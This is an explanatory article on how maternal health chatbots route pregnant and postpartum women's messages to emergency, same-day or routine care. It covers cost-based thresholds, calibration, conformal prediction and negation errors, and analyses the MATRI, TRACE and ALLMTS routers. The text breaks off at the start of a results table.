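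In poor areas, the cost of travel can keep patients from getting to hospital. The *Community Level Interventions for Pre-eclampsia* (CLIP) trials in India, Pakistan and Mozambique aimed to get women with dangerous blood pressure to hospital sooner. According to *Economic evaluation of Community Level Interventions for Pre-eclampsia (CLIP)*, the programme included raising money in advance for transport and treatment, and getting the family's permission for the woman to travel.

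If distance and hospital fees double U but D stays the same, the cut-off rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. If distance also doubles D, because a woman who leaves late arrives much later, the cut-off stays at 4.8%. Living in a remote village is therefore not a reason on its own to give more or less cautious advice.

Crowding should raise U, but the evidence on how much is mixed. *The effect of low complexity patients on emergency department waiting times* used Ontario records from 2002 and 2003, covering 4.2 million visits to 110 departments according to NEJM Clinician. It found that patients with minor problems added a negligible amount to other patients' waits. This kind of comparison can miss delays that spread through a queue, such as when a minor case holds up a serious patient's laboratory tests. The study also counted patients as minor only if they walked in, received a low urgency rating and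 went home. A pregnant woman with belly pain may need an ultrasound and an hour of fetal monitoring, so she could take up much more of a department's capacity than these patients did.

The evidence that over-triage causes medical harm is stronger in maternity care, where the AFFIRM trial found more intervention without fewer deaths. For triage by AI, the available figures are projections. Ashour and El-Banna modelled 10,000 emergency department visits and estimated 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses, along with 45 to 120 extra false alarms. If the low ends of the two ranges occur together, as do the high ends, that is three or four false alarms for each additional illness caught. This is a good trade if missing one illness is as bad as 20 false alarms. The estimate depends on assumed illness rates and cut-offs rather than observed patients.

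### Can anyone agree on the ratio?

One objection is that these harms have no common scale. Clinicians, families and health ministries would disagree about how many wasted journeys are as bad as one stillbirth, and many people would refuse to give a number.

Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can act on a risk estimate without a threshold, and any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of an unnecessary intervention. A doctor who recommends a prostate biopsy when the risk of aggressive cancer is above 10% is implicitly treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

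Some organisations choose the threshold openly. NICE's guideline on suspected cancer set a 3% risk for urgent referral of adults, after weighing the financial and clinical costs of referring more people. Few recommendations in its earlier guideline had used a figure below 5%. Other thresholds are chosen mainly for how well a model performs, and the ratio they imply between the harm of a missed case and the harm of an unnecessary referral is a by-product. *A Risk Prediction Model for the Assessment and Triage of Women* (Payne, Hutcheon and colleagues, 2014) presents miniPIERS, which estimates the risk of a serious complication within 48 hours for women with high blood pressure in pregnancy, using only simple information such as symptoms, blood pressure and protein in the urine. The paper proposes transport to hospital at a risk of 25% and closer monitoring from about 15%, mainly because the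 model separated high-risk women well at the upper figure.

| Decision | Cut-off | Implied ratio of D to U |
|---|---|---|
| Transport to hospital (Payne and colleagues) | 25% | 3 to 1 |
| Closer monitoring (Payne and colleagues) | 15% | 5.7 to 1 |
| Prostate biopsy (Vickers and colleagues' example) | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| Emergency advice with D = 20U | 4.8% | 20 to 1 |
| Urgent cancer referral (NICE) | 3% | 32 to 1 |

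In Payne and colleagues' data, the better cut-off depends on the ratio of the harm from a missed complication to the harm from an unneeded transfer. Of 2,081 women, 261 had a complication within 48 hours. The 25% cut-off flags 256 women, including 108 of the 261. Lowering it to just above 5.5% would flag 1,297 women, including 228 who had a complication. That catches 120 more complications but adds 921 unneeded transfers, or 7.7 for each extra complication caught. The lower cut-off is clearly better at a ratio of 20 to 1 and clearly worse at 3 to 1. The women were already in hospital, however, so the counts don't show how many complications earlier transport would have prevented.

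Chatbot designers usually set the cost ratio in words. *Script Gap* (2025), which tested language models on messages from Indian mothers, instructed the models to prefer "Emergency" when in doubt between that label and "Insufficient Information". This implies that missing an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm, but it doesn't specify how much worse, so two models could apply the instruction at very different probabilities of an emergency.

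The reply from Vickers and colleagues shows that a ratio exists, but not that it is the right one or that anyone would defend it. It does make inconsistencies visible, such as a router that accepts a 10% risk for bleeding but only 1% for headache. People often don't need to agree on an exact ratio. Those whose ratios range from 10 to 1 up to 100 to 1 have cut-offs between 9.1% and 1%, so they would give the same advice to anyone whose risk is outside that range.

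### When a question is worth asking

A router often doesn't know the week of pregnancy. Suppose a symptom is an emergency in 40% of cases before some threshold week and in 2% of cases after it, and there is a 10% chance that the user hasn't reached that week. These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

p = 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.058.

Her 5.8% risk is above the 4.8% cut-off, so the router should send her to emergency care even though she is probably past the threshold week. The expected loss is (1 − 0.058)U, or about 0.94U, nearly all of it from unnecessary visits.

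If the router first asks how many weeks pregnant she is, it can give different advice to the two groups.

| Her answer | Chance | Better advice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threshold week | 10% | Emergency | 0.60 × U = 0.60U |
| After the threshold week | 90% | Same-day | 0.02 × 20U = 0.40U |

The average is 0.10 × 0.60U + 0.90 × 0.40U = 0.42U. Asking the question lowers the average by about 0.52U per message, equivalent to half an unnecessary emergency visit, before counting the drawbacks of asking it.

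Waiting for the reply delays care, which matters most for the 4% of users who are before the threshold week and have a real emergency. If the wait does a tenth of the harm of a full delay, the expected harm is 0.04 × 2U = 0.08U. Wrong answers do more harm. If a fifth of the women who are before the threshold week believe they are past it, the saving falls from 0.52U to about 0.37U.

Unanswered questions can cancel the benefit of asking. Suppose the chatbot sends no advice until the user replies, and that leaving an emergency without advice carries a loss of 40U. Counting only the emergencies, each user who never replies adds an expected loss of 0.058 × 40U, or 2.3U. Asking then does more harm than good once about 27% of users fail to reply. The designer can avoid most of this loss by sending conditional advice with the question, for example: "If you are less than 37 weeks, go to hospital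 now. If you are further along, see a clinician today. How many weeks are you?"

A question is useful only if the answer could change the advice. Bleeding that soaks a pad in an hour is an emergency on any day after birth, so the router shouldn't delay its reply to ask for the date of delivery. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), also by Pauker and Kassirer, applies this principle to medical tests by setting two cut-offs for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower cut-off, treat at once above the upper one, and test only in between. In the example above, if asking has a total disutility of 0.1U, the router should ask whenever the chance that the woman is before the threshold week is between about 1.4% and 83%. Tests with incomplete messages can show whether chatbots do ask.

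### Why false alarms dominate when emergencies are rare

A router's precision depends on prevalence, the share of messages that need escalation. MATRI had an escalation recall of 88.5% and a false-alarm rate of 13.3% on a benchmark where 60% of messages needed escalation. The table applies those two rates to 1,000 messages at other prevalences.

| Share needing escalation | Correctly escalated | False alarms | Missed | Precision |
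|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 531 | 53 | 69 | 91% |
| 20% | 177 | 106 | 23 | 62% |
| 5% | 44 | 126 | 6 | 26% |
| 1% | 9 | 132 | 1 | 6% |

At a prevalence of 5%, three of every four escalations are false alarms. That doesn't make the router useless, because a 26% chance of needing urgent care may be well worth acting on. To judge this, Vickers and colleagues use net benefit:

net benefit = recall × prevalence − false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence) × w.

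Here w is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. Two simpler policies serve as comparisons, escalating everyone and escalating no one. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, w is 0.05. At 5% prevalence, the router's net benefit is then 0.038, equivalent to 38 correct escalations per 1,000 messages with no false alarms. Escalating everyone scores 0.0025 and escalating no one scores 0. With these rates, the router beats both policies if a missed case is between about 3 and about 140 times as bad as a false alarm.

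The ranking changes at the benchmark's own prevalence of 60%. With the same 20 to 1 ratio, the router scores 0.53 and escalating everyone scores 0.58. So many of the messages are urgent that the 69 missed cases outweigh the false alarms the router avoids. A benchmark with this many emergencies can make a router look more precise and less useful than it would at a lower prevalence.

These calculations assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same in live use, which is doubtful. A 13.3% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 escalations in the 781 real questions that Jha and colleagues used, but they counted only 17 template replies. Everyday questions about diet or sleep may be easier to recognise as harmless than the benchmark's cases. The system may also have missed urgent messages, since experts checked its routing only for those 17.

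Prevalence also differs greatly between services. Jagga and colleagues report that TRACE flagged 18.7% of 152,421 live queries as emergencies, including false alarms. Its users are mostly families who have received hospital care, and include women with high-risk pregnancies, so emergencies are probably more common among them than among the general public.

### Calibration

The cut-off works only if the router's probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated if about 5% of the messages it gives a 5% risk turn out to need emergency care. A model can rank cases in the right order without being calibrated. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten leaves the ranking intact, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would then be told that his risk is 4% and might decline the biopsy.

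Something similar can happen when a model is used in a new hospital. *Validation of the fullPIERS model for predicting severe maternal outcomes in preeclampsia* (Teichmann, Guida and colleagues, 2026) tested fullPIERS, a relative of miniPIERS that also uses blood tests, on 1,581 women in five Brazilian centres. The model ranked the women's risk moderately well, but its median predicted risk was 0.9%, while 14.9% of them had a severe complication. A few very high predictions could pull the average above the median, though based on the study's figures, the average was no more than about 9%. Part of the gap may exist because the model predicts complications within 48 hours, while the study counted any during the hospital stay.

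Teichmann and colleagues found that 2.35% was the best cut-off for their patients in Brazil, though it missed 42% of the women who had a complication. They cite studies of the same model that arrived at 0.75% in Peru, 5.5% in the United States and 7.95% in Mexico. The Brazilian figure comes from the Youden index, which picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity and ignores how harmful each kind of error is. The four figures therefore can't be read as national views of how bad a complication is. Where 14.9% of women have a complication, the Youden cut-off is best only if missing one is about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

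Designers can often repair calibration by rescaling a model's predictions with local data, as Payne and colleagues did before testing miniPIERS in richer countries, where complications were about half as common. Chatbot developers rarely have enough data to do this. Among 100 messages with a true risk of 5%, chance could easily produce two emergencies or eight, so a test of that size can't show whether the group's risk is above or below a 4.8% cut-off. The labels are also uncertain. Two clinicians who labelled TRACE's test messages as emergency or non-emergency agreed on 83% of them (kappa 0.626). A language model can produce a percentage when prompted, but designers have no reason to use that number in the formula without checking its calibration in the same way.

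### Abstention and conformal prediction

A router that can't classify a message with confidence can abstain and pass it to a nurse. This is attractive where nurses are on duty, but the router needs a good signal of when to abstain, and language models don't reliably provide one.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) removed key details from medical exam questions and gave models an explicit option to decline. Even accurate models often answered anyway. Adding the option to decline raised the models' measured uncertainty much more than removing the details did. This is worrying for a router because missing details are the best reason to abstain. Agreement among repeated answers is also an imperfect sign that they are correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) sampled eight answers to each exam question from a small, eight-billion-parameter model. When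 all eight agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time.

Conformal prediction deals with uncertainty by returning a set of possible tiers instead of one. The designer scores each message in a calibration set, where the correct tiers are known, as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct tier. A high score means the model did badly. The designer then sets a limit that about 90% of these scores fall below. For a new message, the returned set contains every tier whose score would be below that limit. If new messages come from the same population as the calibration messages, the returned set will contain the correct tier at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model is poor.

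High coverage does not by itself show that a model's predictions are useful. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, Adetunji and Oyewusi (2026) tried to predict early delivery from electrical activity in the womb, using recordings from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended before 37 weeks. The model ranked a preterm case above a term case 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. Coverage was still 89.7%, close to the 90% target, because 72.7% of the predictions included both outcomes and so could not be wrong. When the model predicted a single outcome, it was right 62.4% of the time, whereas predicting a term birth for everyone would have been right for 87% of the pregnancies. A router with these results that sent uncertain cases to a clinician would refer nearly three-quarters of its users and often be wrong about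 the rest.

Average coverage can also hide failures in the emergency tier. If emergencies make up 5% of messages, a router could leave the correct tier out of the set for every one of them and still reach 95% coverage overall. Adetunji and Oyewusi set a separate limit for each outcome to prevent this. Doing the same for a router would require enough labelled emergencies to set a limit for the emergency tier alone.

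Coverage also does not depend on D or U. Suppose the calibration step admits every tier with a probability of at least 15%, and the model gives a message a 12% chance of emergency, 70% of same-day and 18% of pass-through. The set leaves out the emergency tier, although 12% is far above the cost rule's 4.8% cut-off. A designer who wants to use both coverage and the cost rule has to apply the cost rule to the probabilities first, and use the size of the set only to decide when a person should look at the message.

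Wang and colleagues control the error rate among the questions the system answers, which is closer to what a service needs. With a permitted error rate of 15%, their method answered 55% of the questions on which the model's answers had agreed at once, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. This guarantee also fails if live questions differ from the calibration questions, as they would when a service adds a language or starts enrolling women earlier in pregnancy.

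### What the formula needs from outside

Decision theory can't supply values for p, D or U. Guidelines list danger signs but don't give the probability that a woman who types "my belly hurts" has one of the conditions that cause them. D depends on how much harm a delay of a few hours causes, and no study has measured that for reduced fetal movement.

Choosing whose values to use is as much a political decision as a technical one. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the formula for how strongly the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A doctor can ask about this in a consultation, but a router applies one ratio to everyone, whether they would go to hospital at the slightest doubt or would lose their job by going. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that doctors have made little use of the original model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far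 from those they act on.

Even a sensible cut-off can fail to help patients if the care they reach is poor. In the CLIP trials, health workers visited pregnant women at home with an app based on miniPIERS. Depending on the calculated risk, the app recommended transport to hospital within 4 hours or within 24 hours, which is close to the split between emergency and same-day care (*Community Health Worker Evaluation of Implementing an mHealth Application*). *The Community-Level Interventions for Pre-eclampsia (CLIP) cluster randomised trials* (von Dadelszen, Bhutta and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results for 69,330 pregnancies. Most women accepted referral when the health workers advised it, but the programme didn't reduce death or serious illness of the mother or baby. The rate was 24% with the programme and 22% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Only 58% of the women in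 the programme received any visit, and the programme did little to improve the hospitals. If a hospital can't treat a woman when she arrives, getting there sooner prevents little harm, so D is small however dangerous her condition is.

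## A benchmark of 150 patient profiles: the MATRI router in India

The cost rule needs the probability that a user has an emergency, but MATRI's router doesn't estimate one. It searches the message for phrases that suggest an emergency, then measures how closely the text resembles a list of emergency symptoms. A language model later makes a separate assessment. Jha and colleagues built the system for a WhatsApp service that sends weekly pregnancy advice in English, Hindi and Assamese and gains 1,500 to 3,000 users a month. Many users have limited health literacy and face long or costly journeys to a clinician. Their questions tend to be short and vague, and often mix languages.

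### One message, step by step

Given the earlier message, "I'm pregnant and my belly hurts since this morning, what should I do?", MATRI first determines the user's life stage. If the messaging platform already has her week of pregnancy, MATRI uses it. Otherwise, it looks for text patterns such as "weeks pregnant", "trimester" or "since delivery". If it finds none, it assumes the user is pregnant.

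That default is correct here, but it isn't always the cautious choice. Under MATRI's policy, severe headache with vision changes is an emergency in pregnancy and a same-day case after birth, so mistaking a new mother for a pregnant woman raises her tier. A fever of 102°F (38.9°C) is a same-day case in pregnancy but an emergency in a very young baby, so mistaking the baby's fever for a pregnant woman's lowers the tier.

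The router then searches for explicit signs of danger. Its emergency patterns cover suicidal thoughts, domestic violence, heavy bleeding, seizures, chest pain or breathlessness, and warning signs of high blood pressure. Its same-day patterns cover breast infection, reduced fetal movement, urinary infection with fever, and infected wounds. "My belly hurts" matches none of the examples Jha and colleagues give.

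When no pattern matches, the router compares meanings. A small language model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts an English version of the message into a vector, a list of 384 numbers. It does the same for 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms, and the router calculates the cosine of the angle between the message's vector and each description's. Two texts with similar meanings usually have vectors that point in similar directions, which gives a cosine close to 1. The highest cosine decides the tier:

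- 0.50 or more: emergency
- 0.30 to just under 0.50: same-day
- below 0.30: pass-through

If the message about belly pain scored 0.44 (an invented figure) against a description of severe abdominal pain, the router would put it in the same-day tier.

After an emergency decision, the system sends a template reply and stops. Depending on the danger, the reply gives a crisis line, a domestic violence helpline or an instruction to get emergency care immediately. After a same-day decision, the system still retrieves guideline passages and writes an answer, then puts the same-day template above it. The woman would read that she should see a clinician today, followed by general information about abdominal pain. If that information is reassuring, it could weaken the instruction.

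In the published pseudocode, the pattern search runs on the original message, and only the cosine step uses the English translation. The example patterns are all in English. Unless the full set includes Hindi and Assamese patterns, a message in either language would probably match nothing, and the router would have only the cosine step as protection. Life-stage detection would have the same problem, so a Hindi message about a newborn could be assigned the default stage, pregnancy.

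### How "no fever" can hide heavy bleeding

A woman who writes "I have no heavy bleeding" shouldn't trigger the bleeding pattern, so MATRI ignores a match if "not", "no", "never", "without" or "denies" appears in the 50 characters before it.

In "no fever but heavy bleeding", the word "no" begins 13 characters before "heavy", so the check as described would cancel the match even though the woman is reporting heavy bleeding. This is inferred from the rule; Jha and colleagues don't report such a failure. The cancelled match needn't decide the outcome, because a message that matches no pattern goes on to the cosine step, where this one may well resemble a description of heavy bleeding.

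The message "Baby not moving, heavy bleeding" could get a worse result. By the same inference, the "not" cancels the emergency match for bleeding, "baby not moving" matches a same-day pattern, and the router returns the same-day tier without calculating a cosine. The router would then give less urgent advice for two danger signs together than for heavy bleeding alone, and only the check after generation could correct it.

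Software for reading medical notes has long dealt with this problem by limiting how much of the text a negation applies to. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (van Es, Reteig and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used method, ConText, in which words such as "but" end the negation. In "No signs of infection, but pneumonia persists", ConText treats the infection as absent and the pneumonia as present. MATRI's published rule has no such words.

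Adding them would help but wouldn't solve the problem. If a negation ended at every comma, "no bleeding, seizures or chest pain" would be read as a report of seizures. If it continued past commas, the abrasion in "no abdominal pain, abrasion on leg" would be wrongly negated, an error that van Es and colleagues found in their data. In general practitioners' notes, only 67.4% of the terms that the ConText rules marked as negated were actually negated, compared with 95.0% for a trained language model. Those notes were by Dutch clinicians, and patients' messages with little punctuation may be even harder to interpret. For a router, wrongly cancelling a danger sign is usually worse than wrongly keeping one, so it should keep the match when a negation is doubtful.

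### Why a similarity score is not a probability

The thresholds of 0.50 and 0.30 are cosine similarities, which measure how alike two texts are on a scale that varies from model to model. They should not be read as probabilities. If 0.50 were the probability of an emergency, the cost rule would imply that a dangerous delay is no worse than an unnecessary hospital visit. That would contradict MATRI's stated policy that too much escalation is better than a missed emergency.

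*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six models' cosines with human ratings of sentence similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 for one model and 0.189 for another. Replacing MATRI's model but keeping its thresholds could therefore drastically change the router's behaviour.

MATRI's model was among the better ones in this comparison. Its cosines differed from the human ratings by 0.084 on average, and Tacheny reduced this to about 0.025 by fitting a curve that converts each cosine into an expected rating. The corrected score measures similarity more accurately, but to estimate the probability of an emergency, designers would have to fit the curve to messages that clinicians had labelled by urgency.

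Even that curve would depend on how common emergencies are. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of emergencies and 3% of all other messages score above 0.50.

| Share of emergencies | Chance of an emergency above 0.50 | Chance of an emergency below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in MATRI's benchmark | 90% | 15% |
| 1% | 17% | 0.4% |

With a cut-off of 4.8%, even messages below the threshold should go to emergency care when 30% of all messages are emergencies, but not when 1% are. The scores and the threshold are the same in both rows.

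The lack of calibration matters most for the same-day tier. All 22 descriptions are of emergencies, so the cosine step treats a message as a same-day case when it resembles an emergency less closely. A lower chance of an emergency can justify a less urgent tier, but the cosine is not a calibrated probability and partly reflects how clearly someone writes. A woman who describes severe bleeding indirectly may be placed in the same-day tier even though her condition is as dangerous as that of a woman who types "heavy bleeding".

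MATRI's model is also weak on numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in the number. A model chose correctly if the question's vector was closer to the correct answer's than to the wrong answer's. With two-digit numbers, MATRI's model chose correctly 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance. The sentences were about finance, but the result suggests that the cosine step would hardly distinguish leaking fluid at 33 weeks from leaking fluid at 38 weeks. MATRI's separate search for the week can compensate only where a rule uses the week to set the tier.

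Negation is also a problem for vectors. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that sentences and their negations, such as "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", had cosine similarities between 0.6 and 1. The comparison didn't include MATRI's model. If that model behaves similarly, "I have no heavy bleeding" could score above 0.50 against a description of heavy bleeding. The cosine step would then send the woman to emergency care even though the negation check had correctly cancelled the pattern match.

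Operators of another question-answering tool can choose between a cosine method, which the tool's documentation, IDinsight's *Urgency Detection*, describes as fast and cheap, and a classifier built on a large language model. MATRI uses both kinds of method in sequence.

### The check after generation

If the router doesn't choose the emergency tier, GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, drafts an answer from the guideline passages. Its instructions tell it to put a label on the first line: "PASS", "SAME-DAY" or one of three emergency labels. The system reads the label and removes it before sending the answer. If the label is an emergency one, the system discards the draft and uses an emergency template instead. This check can only raise the router's tier, so it can catch cases the router missed but can't undo a false alarm.

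This check accounted for 160 of the 263 escalations in the benchmark, so the router itself made only 103. The router alone therefore caught at most 103 of the 270 urgent cases, or 38%. If all 24 of the system's false alarms came from the router, it caught 79, or 29%. Both figures assume that the router had passed the other 160 messages through, rather than marking them for same-day care before the check raised their urgency.

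Jha and colleagues describe the router as a quick, simple step for clear cases and don't expect it to be perfectly accurate. It can also reply when the language model is slow or unavailable, which matters because MATRI allows 60 seconds for a response and up to three retries. But the router catches at most 38% of urgent cases, and the safety of the rest depends on a label from the same model that writes the answer.

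*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) proposes a stricter separation for patients who have left hospital. Its router sends life-threatening messages directly to a human clinician, on the principle that no language model should handle the reply. The design protects only patients whose emergencies the router detects, and it requires a clinician on duty. If MATRI had used this design with its current router and no later check, at least 62% of the urgent cases in the benchmark would have received an ordinary answer.

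Another option is to have a separate model do the check. In *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026), one model writes the answer and another scores it for clinical risk and unsupported claims. The system sends the answer only if both scores are low, and otherwise revises or blocks it. This takes about 13.8 seconds per question, a negligible delay for someone who may need hours to reach a hospital, though the extra model calls add to the cost of each message.

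A separate check also makes mistakes. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki et al., 2026) compared two ways of checking replies from mental health chatbots. In one, a language model judged each reply against written safety rules. In the other, the same model answered factual questions about the conversation, such as whether the reply contained a crisis line, and a program applied the rules to its answers. The methods agreed on only 104 of 294 conversations. The judge called for a crisis line in 55 of the 65 replies that already had one. When asked the factual question, the same model recognised the crisis line in 54 of those 55.

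That result favours asking a model for specific facts over asking it for a verdict, as MATRI does with its label. But the fact-based method had a higher false-alarm rate for crises, 48.1% compared with 28.4% for the judge. It assumed the most dangerous possibility for every uncertain fact, so an unclear message counted as a crisis. After Lyu and colleagues revised the rules and the factual questions, the method blocked answers to 16% of borderline but acceptable health questions, up from 6%. The two clinicians on the project saw these figures and chose to keep the cautious setting.

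### The results by tier

Jha and colleagues' clinical partners wrote 150 patient profiles, each with a combination of symptoms, a stage of pregnancy and the tier they considered right. There were 45 emergencies, 45 same-day cases and 60 that needed no escalation. The team turned each profile into a question that imitated real messages, for example by varying how alarmed the user sounded. Testing each question in English, Hindi and Assamese gave 450 evaluations.

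MATRI escalated 239 of the 270 urgent cases (88.5%) and raised 24 false alarms among the other 180. The 88.5% is escalation recall, which pools both urgent tiers, although Jha and colleagues call it "emergency recall." MATRI escalated 131 of the 135 emergencies (97.0%), but it downgraded 14 of those 131 to the same-day tier. It escalated 108 of the 135 same-day cases (80.0%).

The paper doesn't state how many same-day cases received same-day advice, but its other figures determine the number:

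1. Exact-tier accuracy was 66.4%. Of 450 evaluations, only 299 correct ones round to that percentage.
2. MATRI correctly passed through 180 − 24 = 156 messages.
3. It put 131 − 14 = 117 emergencies in the emergency tier.
4. That leaves 299 − 156 − 117 = 26 same-day cases in the right tier.
5. MATRI escalated 108 same-day cases, so it raised the other 108 − 26 = 82 to emergency and missed 135 − 108 = 27.

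This derivation assumes that exact-tier accuracy and the escalation counts both score the final decisions, after the later check. The reported accuracy of 66.4% supports that assumption because it is higher than the router could have reached alone. With 103 escalations, the router could have placed at most 103 urgent cases and 180 others correctly, a total of 283, or 62.9%.

In the table below, x is the unknown number of false alarms that went to the emergency tier.

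| Reference label | Emergency | Same-day | Pass-through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 117 | 14 | 4 | 135 |
| Same-day | 82 | 26 | 27 | 135 |
| Pass-through | x | 24 − x | 156 | 180 |

MATRI put only 19% of same-day cases in the same-day tier and three times as many in the emergency tier. Overall, it over-triaged in 106 of the 450 evaluations (23.6%) and under-triaged in 45 (10.0%).

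The instructions for the later check may explain much of the over-triage. They list signs that require an emergency label, including severe pain, severe swelling and vision changes, and tell the model to be cautious when unsure. The published version has no matching list for the same-day tier, so the model has little guidance on when "today" is enough. The instructions also conflict with the router in places. They class absent fetal movement as an emergency, but the router's pattern for a baby that isn't moving belongs to the same-day tier. That symptom is also the subject of a clinical dispute.

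In this test, same-day advice from MATRI did not reliably indicate lower danger. The system gave it in 40 to 64 evaluations, depending on x, and 14 of those (22% to 35%) were emergencies.

A simpler system that escalated the same messages as MATRI but sent them all to emergency care would have placed 131 + 156 = 287 correctly, or 63.8%. MATRI's same-day tier added only 12 correct placements, because it placed 26 same-day cases correctly but downgraded 14 emergencies. If a dangerous delay is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency visit, the simpler system is better, because the 14 downgrades are as bad as 280 unnecessary visits and the tier avoided between 26 and 50.

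The conclusion depends on the benchmark's equal numbers of emergencies and same-day cases. If there are more than about 11 same-day cases per emergency in live use and the error rates stay the same, the visits avoided outweigh the delays even before counting false alarms.

### What the profiles can and cannot show

A constructed benchmark can include enough rare cases to count errors. If 1% of live messages were emergencies, a team would have to label about 4,500 messages to find 45 emergencies. Designers can also compare versions of a system on identical profiles and use the reference labels to find confusion between tiers, which pooled recall does not show.

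Each profile appears three times in the 450 evaluations, so they carry less information than 450 independent evaluations would. If all 135 emergency evaluations were independent, a 95% confidence interval for emergency escalation would run from about 93% to 99%. If the three versions of a profile tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 45 and the interval widens to about 87% to 99%.

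The partners who wrote the profiles also helped define which symptoms MATRI should escalate, so the benchmark partly measures whether MATRI follows its designers' policy. An independent group of clinicians might have drawn the line between the urgent tiers differently. Jha and colleagues recommend using constructed tests to guide design choices, including those about triage. If they adjusted MATRI after seeing its results on these profiles, its score on new profiles would probably be lower.

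Another difficulty is that the partners assigned each profile's tier before anyone wrote the question. If the question leaves out a decisive detail, the label still reflects it, but the router must classify the message without it. A question that includes every detail is clearer than many real messages. The wording may also miss local habits, such as typing Hindi in the Latin alphabet. *Script Gap* found that language models scored 5 to 12 F1 points lower in triage on such romanized messages than on messages in the same languages' own scripts.

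For Jha and colleagues, three maternal health experts also reviewed the 17 template replies that MATRI sent in response to the 781 real questions.

| Template reply | Experts' view of the message | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency escalation | Potential crisis | 4 of 4 |
| Refusal as off-topic | Routine | 10 of 11 |
| Refusal as off-topic | Potential crisis | 1 of 2 |

Only four of the 17 were escalations. All four were correct, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval still includes a true precision of about 50%. In one of the two errors, MATRI refused a nutrition question. In the other, more serious error, it refused a vague description of pain that the experts considered a potential crisis. Jha and colleagues report no missed emergencies among the escalations, but a missed emergency is one that wasn't escalated. Any missed emergencies would be among the 764 messages that triggered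 no template or among the refusals, where the experts found the potential crisis.

The team also compared versions of the system on the 781 questions, with another language model scoring the replies. The versions with the router scored better on flagging emergencies but worse on matching the user's language, because the templates existed only in English. A correct escalation is of little use to an Assamese speaker who can't read the instruction, and recall doesn't measure that failure. Jha and colleagues concluded that a live service needs templates in each language.

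A separate expert review of 59 ordinary answers gives some evidence about messages that MATRI didn't escalate. The experts found no serious safety problems, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.1%. They also found two serious errors of fact, both in replies to questions that lacked important details. One reply said the baby's slow growth might be normal without stressing that a clinician should assess it. The other gave reassurance that applied only at a certain stage of pregnancy, although the woman hadn't said how far along she was. A later randomized pilot measured how much people used the service rather than how accurately it routed them, so these offline tests remain the main evidence on MATRI's triage.

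## Routers that apply written clinical rules: TRACE and ALLMTS

In TRACE and ALLMTS, a language model reads the text and fills in a form, recording which symptoms the patient has or which of a guideline's questions have the answer "yes". Fixed rules that clinicians wrote then convert the form into an urgency level. The same form always gives the same level, and staff can look up which rule produced it. MATRI instead relies for most of its escalations on a label that a language model writes above its own draft answer.

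The rule-based part of this design is decades old. As *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) notes, early frameworks such as the Arden Syntax and PROforma ran clinical rules on structured data. Someone first had to enter that data in the right fields, but a worried mother on WhatsApp will describe the problem in her own words. Language models make it practical to apply such rules to ordinary sentences.

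### From message to rule in TRACE

Noora Health, the non-profit behind TRACE, trains families in Indian district hospitals to care for mothers and newborns. After the families go home, its nurses answer their questions over WhatsApp. In the first version of its triage system, a language model received each message with a list of danger signs and classified the message as an emergency or not.

Jagga and colleagues found that version hard to correct. Staff had to read the model's reasoning one message at a time to understand its mistakes, and they had to rerun the full evaluation after every change to the prompt in case it had broken something else. The clinicians had been following an unwritten decision tree, which they wrote down for TRACE.

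TRACE processes a message in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, translates the message into English. Messages arrive in seven languages, mostly typed in the Latin alphabet, which makes triage by language models less accurate, as *Script Gap* found.
2. The same model picks out the patient's symptoms, using a vocabulary that maps 745 everyday phrasings to 184 standard symptoms. "Passing large clots" and "bleeding ho rahi hai" both become vaginal bleeding.
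3. The model also notes any context in the message, such as the trimester or the baby's age.
4. A program applies 231 rules to the symptoms, the context and the patient's stored record. The record holds one of eight care categories, such as routine or high-risk pregnancy, and may include a due date or the baby's date of birth.

Of the 231 rules, 141 depend on a single symptom, such as a seizure, which is an emergency for anyone. The other 90 also require a second symptom or a particular context. Burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency only with a fever, and a swollen leg after birth only with chest pain or trouble breathing, a combination that can mean a blood clot has reached the lungs.

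TRACE's program returns only "emergency" or "non-emergency", so its designers have to assign same-day cases to one of the two. For example, TRACE counts burning urination with fever as an emergency, while MATRI places urinary infection with fever in its same-day tier. TRACE's scores therefore measure how well it finds what Noora's clinicians call emergencies, but not whether it would separate patients who need care immediately from those who need it the same day.

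### TRACE on 427 real messages

Jagga and colleagues compared four systems on 427 messages from the service, including 147 emergencies. All four used the same model and translations. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Its last two columns are counts derived from the published rates.

| System | Recall | Precision | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
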